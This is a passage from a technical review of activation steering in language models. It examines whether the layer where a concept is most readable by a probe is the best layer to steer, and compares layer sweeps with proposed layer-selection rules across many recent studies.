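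Suppose the separation curve for "red" peaks at layer 10. The curve compares texts that mention something red with texts that don't, so a model that recorded only that red appeared somewhere would produce the same peak as one that bound red to an object. Testing for binding requires two groups of texts that contain the same features but pair them differently.

Even then, S can miss a binding that the model represents perfectly. For an invented example based on Feng and Steinhardt's tags, suppose the activations include one number for red's tag and one for the square's tag, each equal to 1 for the first object in the text and −1 for the second.

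| | Square mentioned first | Square mentioned second | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is red | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| The circle is red | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

If both orders are equally common, the means are identical and S is 0. But the two numbers match whenever the square is red and differ otherwise, so comparing them would always give the correct binding. Henry's curves may also fail to show a binding because they come from the last token of each text, while a model may keep the link at the tokens for the objects.

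Separation also doesn't show whether the model has committed. The Othello model's choice of game stayed readable for three layers after steering had stopped working. A concept can also separate cleanly without affecting the output. Li and colleagues, in their paper on world models, describe a network whose activations have two parts. The first part contains the concept, but later layers read only the second, so S could be high at that layer even though no edit to the first part would change the output. They also point out that several layers of a transformer may read and rewrite the same information. An experimenter may therefore be able to read a concept from one layer but have to edit several to change how the model uses it.

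## Why the most readable layer may be a poor place to steer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and then steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. They have good reasons to expect this to work. Later layers read the residual stream through linear maps, so they can use any direction that a linear probe can read. Examples with and without the concept also overlap least at the layer where the probe is most accurate, which should make the steering vector less noisy. Probing also takes less compute than testing a steering vector at every layer, which requires generating and scoring text many times.

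Later layers can read the direction but may not use it. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at layer 9 because probes for every topic were close to their best there. The effect faded within a few layers, so the model's behaviour didn't change. It lasted to the output only when the paper steered a range of layers.

### An earlier warning from editing facts

People who edit facts in a model's weights once relied on a similar assumption. They looked for a fact's location with causal tracing, which starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter adds noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of Seattle's probability returns. An editing method called ROME makes the model give a new answer by changing the weights of one feed-forward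 layer, chosen from average tracing results.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and found that tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts that tracing found there (a correlation of −0.13), and the correlation was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

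That comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

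Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit at one layer can override what the model has built up at others. This result is about editing weights, so it doesn't carry over directly to steering. However, tracing intervenes on the model, while a probe only observes it, so a probe seems even less likely than tracing to show where to make a change.

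### Emotions in three models

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption for steering itself, in three models. They collected activations for anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, with 25 examples of each emotion in each of text, audio and images. Their steering formula scales each push to ‖h‖, the length of the vector it is added to:

h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here v is the emotion's direction, with length 1, and α was 0.12 in the main experiments. A separate classifier scored the model's text, and the steering effect is the rise in the probability that the classifier gave to the intended emotion. The layer sweep covered only joy, anger and sadness.

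| Model | Layers | Most readable layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Before the comparison, Wang and colleagues set two criteria, and meeting either would count as a dissociation. One was a gap of at least five layers between the two peaks, which all three models met. The other was a correlation below 0.30, which no model met. Steering tended to work better at more readable layers, even though the peaks were far apart.

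The peak for Qwen also depends on an unusual probe, which Wang and colleagues trained on audio or images and tested on text. An ordinary text probe might peak at a different layer. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' probe had already reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, which was also the best steering layer, so choosing the earliest layer with near-maximum accuracy would have worked well.

Wang and colleagues call the band of best steering layers, from 0.48 to 0.74, an "architectural invariant", but three models are weak evidence for that. If you picked one layer at random from each of three models, all three would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. The peak of MiniCPM's sweep may also be noise, because steering four of its layers towards joy had an effect of only +0.022, with an interval that included zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which changed the language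 that models write in, found that the best layer varied with the model, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the change.

### Where the 26-fold figure comes from

The paper's headline result is that steering in the right zone is about 26 times as strong as steering at the most readable layer. It comes from steering Qwen towards joy on 30 prompts:

| Layers steered | Effect | 95% interval | Effect of a random direction |
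|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 alone | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 alone | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

Steering four layers had an effect of 0.549, compared with 0.021 for layer 27 alone, a ratio of about 26. Layer 18 alone had about 7 times the effect of layer 27. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.021 and 0.549 mainly to where they steered. But moving from layer 27 to layer 18 raised the effect by only 0.131, while going from layer 18 to all four layers raised it by another 0.397. By that measure, three quarters of the gap came from steering more layers.

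Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, the four layers together would be about 4 times as strong as layer 27, not 26. Layer 18's interval includes zero and overlaps with layer 27's, so these 30 prompts don't establish that layer 18 is better.

The full sweep is better evidence because it used 100 generations per layer for each emotion and strength. The effect on joy was +0.194 at layer 18, and effects were near zero from layer 25 onwards, so the choice of layer seems to matter for joy. The best single-layer effects for anger and sadness were only +0.079 and +0.040, so their peaks are less certain.

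Layer 27 is also a weak baseline because it is the last layer. As with layer 8 of the Othello models, no later layer can act on a change made there.

### Information present, and layers left to use it

Wang and colleagues propose that steering a layer works when the concept is already present there and enough layers remain to act on it. They write this as

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

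where probe(L) is the probe's accuracy and L_max is the number of the last layer. The thresholds θ and τ are the accuracy and the number of remaining layers that steering needs before it has any effect.

For Qwen, L_max is 27 and the fitted thresholds are θ = 0.54 and τ = 0. In an invented example, the probe's accuracy is 0.60 at layer 10, 0.80 at layer 20 and 0.84 at layer 27. The formula gives 0.06 × 17 = 1.02 at layer 10, 0.26 × 7 = 1.82 at layer 20, and 0.30 × 0 = 0 at layer 27. Layer 20 scores highest, although layer 27 is more readable.

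The logit lens suggests why the remaining layers might matter. In Qwen, the word for the emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth among possible next tokens until layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. Steering before the jump can affect which words become likely, because later layers still have to turn a general emotion into particular words, while steering after it has to outweigh differences in likelihood that are already in place.

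The timing only just fits this account. Wang and colleagues had predicted that steering would peak within four layers of the jump, and they counted the peak as layer 19, exactly four layers away. In their sweep, the peak was at layer 20 for a stronger push and at layer 18 for a weaker one, and layer 18 falls outside the predicted range.

The formula's successes are also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately for each model to predict a single number, the best steering layer, so it isn't surprising that the formula matched Qwen's peak exactly and came within one layer of Phi-4's.

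Its failure on MiniCPM is more informative. The formula predicted that steering would work best at layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. Different thresholds couldn't have fixed this, because the formula can never place the best steering layer after the most readable one. MiniCPM's probe is most accurate at layer 10, and after that its accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that each model may also have a minimum depth for steering to work. Alternatively, MiniCPM may have no reliable steering peak.

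### When the vector carries a task

Some vectors work best when added many layers before anything about the answer is readable. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one, Nadaf averaged the last token's activations over prompts with worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, and subtracted the average over prompts without examples.

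Adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right answer 88% of the time. With the logit lens, the right capital was among the top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer, and that peak came at layer 32. (The paper also gives an average steering accuracy of 66.5% over eight wordings of the prompt, so 88% is probably a favourable case.)

This gap is striking, but it compares two different things. The lens was used to look for an answer, such as "Paris", while the vector seems to carry something closer to the instruction "name the capital". When Nadaf applied the lens to function vectors, it mostly produced unrelated word fragments, even for vectors that worked over 90% of the time. A probe trained to recognise the *task* might do well at layer 4.

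Which layer is most readable also depends on the choice of probe. A small neural network trained as a probe had the right capital among its top ten guesses 39.6% of the time, compared with about 13% for a control trained on shuffled answers. It did best at layer 2, close to the best steering layer.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model that Nadaf tested, 58 were both readable and steerable, 10 were steerable but not readable, 3 were readable but not steerable, and 1 was neither, with 10% accuracy as the cut-off. Nadaf had expected many to be readable but not steerable. A task that was readable at some layer was usually steerable too, but often at a different layer. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best steering layer averaged about 14, and the answer first became readable at layer 24.

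Tasks with one-word answers show the opposite pattern. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that steering worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26 for five such tasks in Gemma-2-2B. A trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, a vector from "London" to "Paris" redirected the model's completions at layer 22 but not at layer 13.

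In this case, logit lens accuracy predicted the steering effect much better than the trained probe did. The rank correlation between lens accuracy and the steering effect across layers was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five tasks. Billa argues that a steering vector works when the model's output step converts it into a higher score for the intended word, which is close to what the lens measures.

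The answer has already appeared in the lens by these late layers, so steering doesn't always have to come before that point. The three kinds of vector may need different amounts of further processing. A "Paris" vector can raise the score of "Paris" almost directly. A vector for naming capitals presumably has to be added before the layers that look capitals up, and an emotion vector has to influence the choice of many different words. That would explain why they peak in late, early and middle layers, respectively, but none of these studies compared all three kinds of vector in one model.

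### A good direction for reading can be a poor one for steering

Some researchers also reuse the probe's weights as the steering vector. Suppose a concept raises two numbers in the activations by 2 each, so the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is (2, 2). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. If they vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (0.22, 2). The probe gives the first number little weight because it is noisy. But later layers may rely on that number, and steering along (0.22, 2) would barely change it.

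Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference between the means)

Σ measures the variation within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large λ gives the plain difference between the means. In the toy example, λ = 5 gives (0.14, 0.33), which is partway between those two directions.

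They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference between means than the best directions for probing were. For truthfulness, at the layer they studied most closely, the best probing direction had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's effect. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. Wang and colleagues built their vectors from differences between means, so the weakness of probing directions doesn't explain their result at layer 27.

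Sadeghi and Becker also repeated their measurements at ten depths. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the plain difference for steering. The probe score is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: probe score | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: probe score | Sentiment: steering effect |
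|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

(The effects for the two concepts use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

From layer 10 onwards, the probe scores hardly change, but the effect of steering on truthfulness falls by a factor of about 40 and its effect on sentiment almost quadruples. The probe scores therefore don't show that truthfulness is best steered early and sentiment late.

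Even so, the most readable layer wasn't a bad choice. Across the six combinations of model and concept, it gave 68% to 94% of the largest effect at any of the ten depths. That is much better than layer 27 did in Qwen, probably because these probes peaked near the middle of the network. The comparison is imperfect because side effects differed across layers.

### Readings that don't lead to corrections

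Steering can also fail because the readable attribute isn't what causes the behaviour. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried to reduce speech recognition errors by pushing activations for speakers with higher error rates towards those for speakers with lower ones. For sex or gender in Whisper, probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and steering benefit at layer 23, and the rank correlation between them was 0.004. For age in another model, HuBERT, the peaks were at layers 13 and 12 and the correlation was 0.64.

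Steering did not lower any group's word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points in the 22 retested settings, so the ranking of layers by benefit may be quite noisy. In one setting, steering raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as women's from 8% to 99.9%. The error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%, and by the last layer the probe's classifications were almost back to normal.

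*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases, and the model recognised 65 of the 144 hazards they described. A probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982. The paper then steered at that layer, using the difference between the hazards the model had recognised and those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and made 5 wrong, while a random direction corrected 7.

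The other methods did no better. Amplifying features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler parts, changed no answers. Patching at layer 22 corrected six cases but made six correct ones wrong.

Basu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output, but the probe's score may overstate that knowledge. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each text would score about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also applied this vector only at the most readable layer, so the result doesn't show whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

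A study of a robot-control model by Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, shows how a probe can pick up the wrong thing. At layer 0, their probe's estimate of how far the robot was through its task was very accurate, with an R² of 0.95. But the estimate hardly changed when they asked for an apple instead of a pear, so the probe was apparently relying on the images and ignoring the instruction. To shift the estimate by an amount δ, they used

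h' = h + (δ / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the probe's weights. This guarantees that the probe's estimate at layer 0 changes by δ, because w · w = ‖w‖². Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions didn't shift towards those from later in the task. There were plenty of layers left to use the signal, so a lack of remaining layers can't explain this failure.

### When a probe narrows the search

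*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for choosing a layer by readability. It uses a version of Henry's separation score that counts only distance and spread along the steering vector. For multiple-choice questions on five behaviours in three models, steering at the layer with the greatest separation gave a median of 83% of the best improvement available. Trying the top three layers gave 97%. Separation has an advantage over probe accuracy because it can keep growing after a probe has stopped making mistakes. But the study considered only layers 10 to 31, which left out the early layers where Billa found that an accurate probe did not predict successful steering.

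A probe is most useful when its accuracy rises sharply at the token someone plans to edit. In the transformers that Buzeta and colleagues trained on images, colour became readable at the shape's token only after attention had copied it there. Someone who wanted to change a square's colour at the token "square" could sensibly start with the layers just after that rise. At the token "red", a probe could probably read the colour at every layer, so a small peak at layer 20 would be little help in choosing where to intervene.

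Probe accuracy is often nearly flat across many layers, and its peak may be close to the end of the network. Steering at an earlier layer with nearly the same accuracy leaves more layers to act on the change, although one-word answers may still be easiest to steer late. The probe also has to read what the steering vector is meant to change. A failure to read "Paris" is little evidence about a vector for naming capitals, and reading a speaker's sex accurately doesn't show that the speaker's sex causes transcription errors. If steering fails at the most readable layer, it may still work at another.

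## Running a layer sweep, and rules that try to replace it

A layer sweep means steering at each layer in turn and comparing the results. It takes a lot of compute, because each layer must be tested at several steering strengths, with many prompts at each strength. The results can also mislead, since strong steering may damage abilities that nobody meant to change, and the layer that scores best may do so only by chance.

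Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, developed a procedure that deals with most of these problems and used it on seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), refusal, and hallucination (making things up).

### The procedure

Raj first divides each behaviour's examples into three sets. For sycophancy, Raj uses 900 examples to build the steering vectors and 300 to choose the settings, and keeps the other 300 unused until the end. Each example is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour.

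The next step is to build a steering vector at every layer, using the usual difference between means. Raj rescales these vectors so that all seven behaviours' vectors have the same length within each layer.

Comparing settings requires one number for each combination of layer l and strength a. Raj uses B(a, l), the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two answers on offer. The gain from steering is

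gain(a, l) = B(a, l) − B(0, l)

Layer and strength have to vary together, but trying every combination would be slow, so Raj works in two passes. The first pass steers at every layer with a = 1 and a = −1, and finds the layer where B(1, l) − B(−1, l) is largest. The second pass takes the nine layers centred on that one and tries nine strengths from −2 to 2, including 0. Raj then picks the layer with the highest total of

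(largest increase from a positive a) + (largest decrease from a negative a)

In a 32-layer model, the first pass takes 64 steered runs and the second adds at most 54 new ones, for a maximum of 118. Trying all eight nonzero strengths at every layer would take 256.

Raj then measures lost capability at the chosen layer, using three benchmarks that cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. For each benchmark k, L_k(a) is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy, taken from the lower end of its confidence interval. The worst of the three determines whether a strength is acceptable:

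C(a) = the smallest L_k(a)

a is acceptable if C(a) ≥ −ε

Here ε is the loss the experimenter will tolerate, which Raj set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If the three estimates were −0.4, −2.1 and −1.0 points, C would be −2.1, which is acceptable if ε is 3 points but not if it is 1. Raj chooses the acceptable strength with the largest gain, or leaves the model unsteered if no acceptable strength helps.

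Finally, Raj freezes the layer and strength and tests them on the unused examples. The gains averaged 0.125 on the validation examples and 0.124 on the unused ones, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Capability was less stable. With a budget of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. Raj notes that some of the failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

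This procedure fixes the layer before measuring any damage, so its second pass would reject a layer with a slightly smaller gain and far less damage. Measuring capability at the best two or three layers would reduce this risk and add only a modest amount of work.

### How a sweep can pick the wrong layer

A sweep that uses only one strength can easily get the order of the layers wrong. Here is an invented example:

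| Strength | Gain at layer 10 | Gain at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Someone who tested only strength 1 or 2 would choose layer 10, although the largest gain is at layer 20. One reason this can happen is that the typical length of activation vectors changes with depth. Like Wang and colleagues, Raj therefore also measures each push against that length:

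relative strength = |a| × (length of the steering vector) / (typical length of the activations)

Equal relative strengths make for a fairer comparison, but two layers may still have different ideal strengths.

A fixed strength can even make it look as if no layer works. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, such as those for naming capitals, at every layer. They counted how often steering reached at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five worked examples. With the usual strength and numbers of attention heads contributing to the vector, it did so in 20% of the combinations of model and task. When they also searched over strengths and numbers of heads, it did so in 52%.

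A sweep with too few prompts can also pick a layer by chance. Suppose that 22 layers all have a true accuracy of 80% after steering, and an experimenter tests each on 50 questions. If errors were independent across layers, the highest score would average about 90%, even though no layer is better than the others. In practice, the inflation is smaller because every layer is tested on the same questions, so the errors partly overlap. But a gap of two or three questions between neighbouring layers is still weak evidence that one is better, and the highest-scoring layer needs to be retested on new questions.

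Relying on a single metric can also be misleading. Raj chose layers by multiple-choice answers, then had another model score the steered models' free writing from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering against it and 2.77 when steering towards it, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 when steering in either direction. Some damage also didn't show up in the benchmarks. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on school maths problems, which Raj hadn't protected, fell by an average of 10.2 points, although only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear drop.

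A layer sweep for binding should count an intervention as successful only if the square becomes red and the circle stays blue, because a steering vector for "red" can recolour both shapes.

Experimenters can also bias a sweep by choosing a layer after seeing the results they want to report. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) targeted 60% of each model's depth, but used shallower layers in two models. In Gemma-2-27B, it used layer 22 (48%), one of only three layers its tools covered, because the resistance being studied was most common there. In Llama-3.3-70B, it used layer 33 (41%) because steering there gave clearer results. The paper acknowledges that choosing layers this way could introduce bias.

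### How far the best layer moves

Raj's chosen layers fell in a narrow range within each model. They were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, all between 0.35 and 0.52 in relative depth. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, they were 17 to 19, or 0.63 to 0.70. The choice of layer therefore depended more on the model than on the behaviour, at least for these seven behaviours.

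Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report larger differences between tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. One task was steering towards positive sentiment, and another was steering away from sycophancy and towards correcting misconceptions. They used only the part of the steering vector that lies along the directions the output is least sensitive to. The last column below gives the share of inputs on which the steered model still favoured the wrong kind of answer.

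| Task | Model | Layers tested | Best layer (relative depth) | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Qwen2.5-7B | 7, 14, 21 | 21 (0.75) | 0% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 8, 16, 24 | 16 (0.50) | 50% |
| Sentiment | Mistral-7B | 8, 15, 21 | 15 (0.47) | 47% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 14, 16 | 14 (0.50) | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 14, 16 | 14 (0.44) | 25% |
| Sycophancy | Mistral-7B | 19, 20, 21 | 19 (0.59) | 59% |

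In Qwen, the best layer is 21 for sentiment and 14 for sycophancy, while in Mistral it is 15 for sentiment and 19 for sycophancy. But each is only the best of three tested layers, and the three often differed between tasks. For sycophancy in Mistral, Azizi and colleagues tested only layers 19 to 21, while Raj's chosen layers for the same model were all between 13 and 15. In Qwen, they stopped at layer 16, just before the range Raj found. Several of the "best" layers also left the model favouring the wrong answer about half the time, so they may not be good places to steer. The table shows that the best layer can vary, but it is weak evidence for which layer is best.

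Da Silva and colleagues ran a much broader test, with up to 36 models and 11 tasks such as naming antonyms and translating words. The best layers for function vectors and for a similar method called task vectors varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. They found no clear pattern linking these results to architectural differences, including the number of layers, number of attention heads and vocabulary size. They used only 50 word pairs per task for function vectors, so small differences between layers aren't reliable, but the small sample wouldn't explain why some models failed at every layer.

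### Rules based on separation

Most proposed shortcuts reuse the examples that went into the steering vector, so they cost almost nothing to calculate. Hundia and colleagues calculate their separation score, d', from the position of each activation vector h along the steering vector v, which is proportional to h · v:

d' = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋) / 2)

where + and − mark the examples with and without the behaviour. In the toy example of joy, v was (3, 2). The two joyful sentences, (4, 3) and (6, 5), have positions 18 and 28, and the two neutral ones, (1, 2) and (3, 2), have positions 7 and 13. The means are 23 and 10, and the variances are 25 and 9, so d' = 13 / √17 = 3.15. Doing this at every layer gives a ranking before anyone has steered the model.

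Hundia and colleagues' full sweep used 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d' takes 5 runs, and trying the top three takes 15. They measured how much of the benefit each shortcut kept:

share kept = (accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

Some results were well below the medians of 83% for one layer and 97% for three. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 36% without steering, 48% with the top layer, 66% with the top three and 80% with the full sweep, so the shortcuts kept 27% and 68% of the full sweep's gain. For sycophancy in the same model, both shortcuts lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%, while the full sweep raised it to 88%. However, that 4-point drop is only two of the 50 test questions.

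On longer, open-ended answers, the top three layers kept a median of 90% to 100% of the gain, depending on which tokens supplied the activations for the vector. This is better evidence that d' is useful than the multiple-choice results alone.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combined separation with a measure of whether the examples agree. Let d_i be the difference between the two activation vectors in pair i. Their score for a layer is

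S = D + C

D is the share of the variation along v that lies between the two groups, and C is the average cosine similarity between v and each d_i. A layer scores well if the groups are far apart and most pairs differ in the same direction.

### Agreement between examples

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, rank layers by agreement alone. Their alignment score is

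A = average of cos(d_i, d_j) over all pairs of examples i and j

They calculate it at the last token of the prompt. They then search over layer and strength together in a limited number of trials, using a program that chooses each new combination based on the results so far.

The experiments covered 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The best result changed by an average of only 0.16 on a 100-point scale. But in 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, the restriction made steering noticeably worse, by up to 10.8 points. Most of these failures occurred when the layers with high alignment at the last prompt token differed from those with high alignment during the answer. An experimenter can check for that mismatch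 in advance and search more layers if it appears.

Some concepts remained hard to steer even at well-chosen layers. In these cases, different wordings of an instruction gave similar directions for the same question, but the direction changed from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues measure this as

granularity = (average agreement within a question) / A

If the average agreement is 0.8 within a question but 0.4 overall, granularity is 2. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (correlation 0.44) and to have lower best results (−0.46). Both correlations are moderate, so granularity only roughly predicts how difficult a sweep will be.

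### Spread and curvature

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that a layer's score should depend on how widely the differences d_i spread out. They first divide each component of the activations by its standard deviation at that layer. They then treat each difference as a point and join all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the total length of the lines:

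TopoSteer score = sum of the edge lengths in the tree

They prove that more variation between examples raises this score but lowers D when the group means stay the same. This can reverse a ranking of layers. In an invented example with three pairs, each activation is a single number. The three examples without the behaviour have activations of 0 at both layers. The three with it have activations of 2, 3 and 4 at layer A, and 1, 3 and 5 at layer B.

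| Score | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 5.20 | 2.60 |
| LayerNavigator, D + C | 1.87 | 1.63 |
| Alignment, A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopoSteer | 1.24 | 2.11 |

The steering vector is 3 at both layers. The separation scores favour layer A, TopoSteer favours layer B, and alignment can't distinguish them because every difference points the same way. The proof shows that the rules can disagree, but not which is right. It is also surprising that more spread should be better, since an average represents a tight cluster more faithfully than a loose one.

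Nguyen and colleagues tested their rule on six personality traits in five models. They report that it beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, but in their results only a variant that uses the directions of the differences and ignores their lengths matches that count. The main version won seven comparisons, tied one and lost seven.

Across the five models, the average probability of the intended answer was 75.3% without steering. Steering a single layer raised it to 76.6% with a random layer, 77.7% with LayerNavigator, 78.0% with TopoSteer and 79.2% with the direction-only variant. Most of that variant's lead came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, the averages were 81.1% for the variant and 81.0% for LayerNavigator. The comparison used a fixed strength of 1, so a rule could score lower because its layer needed a different strength.

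A selector based on separation alone averaged 76.5% in the same test, no better than a random layer. This conflicts with the good results for d', possibly because this test used a fixed strength, while Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer. Nobody has compared all these rules under the same conditions.

Azizi and colleagues' approach looks at curvature, meaning how quickly the effect of a small change to the steering vector grows. They define a loss, L(v), that is low when the steered model's first word is likely to be one that begins the desired kind of answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The curvature is the matrix of second derivatives:

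H = ∇²L(v)

For example, if L were 50x² + 0.5y², moving 0.1 from zero along x would raise L by 0.5, while moving the same distance along y would raise it by only 0.005, so x is a "sharp" direction and y is a "flat" one. Azizi and colleagues found that pushing along sharp directions tended to have the opposite of the intended effect.

Estimating the sharp and flat directions takes about 40 seconds per layer. The proposed method for choosing a layer is to estimate these directions at a few candidate layers, steer with the flat part of the vector at each, and pick the layer where steering least often pushes inputs the wrong way on a small validation set. The final choice therefore depends on a behavioural test, and curvature mainly improves the vector. The experiments tested three layers per task, so they don't show how close this method would come to the best layer in a full sweep.

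### Choosing a layer for each input

All these methods assume that one layer can work for every prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that it often can't. Making a review more positive might involve concepts such as acting for a film or flavour for a restaurant, and a model may represent these at different layers.

They tested 13 behaviours in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using questions with two answers. For each input, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to

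log p(intended answer) − log p(other answer)

The slope of the line is the input's "steerability". Choosing the best layer for each input raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer. On average, an input's best layer was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

Those gains require knowing the best layer for each prompt in advance. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict it from the prompt. This raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%). The predictor also helped when they changed the wording of the prompts, and on most tests with full written responses. Training it still requires a sweep, because the training data come from steering at every layer for every training prompt.

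To study where such gains come from, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B yes/no questions about six personality traits and steered three layers at a time. To find the largest possible gain, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers on each input and used the correct answers to pick the best. A predictor given only the prompt achieved 93% of that gain in Llama and 66% in Aya, on inputs where the model had room to improve. Across their two ways of setting steering strength, the predictor raised the probability of the intended answer by 26.3 points in Llama, compared with 22.6 for the best fixed set. In Aya the figures were 13.8 and 13.4.

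They then tried a simpler method, using one fixed set of layers for questions where the intended answer was yes, another for questions where it was no, and a classifier to predict which set to apply. This did at least as well as choosing layers for each input in 8 of 12 comparisons in Llama and all 12 in Aya. But finding the two sets took 155 times as many steered runs as training the predictor, and with equal budgets the simpler method did worse in 8 of the 12 comparisons in Llama.

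The format of the questions may therefore explain much of the apparent need for a different layer for each input. It doesn't explain all of it, because in all 12 settings that Nelwan and Wicaksono checked, an input's own best layers worked better than those of another input with the same answer. Gadgil and colleagues' multiple-choice results could have a similar explanation, since a layer might suit answer A better than answer B.

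### Can a rule replace the sweep?

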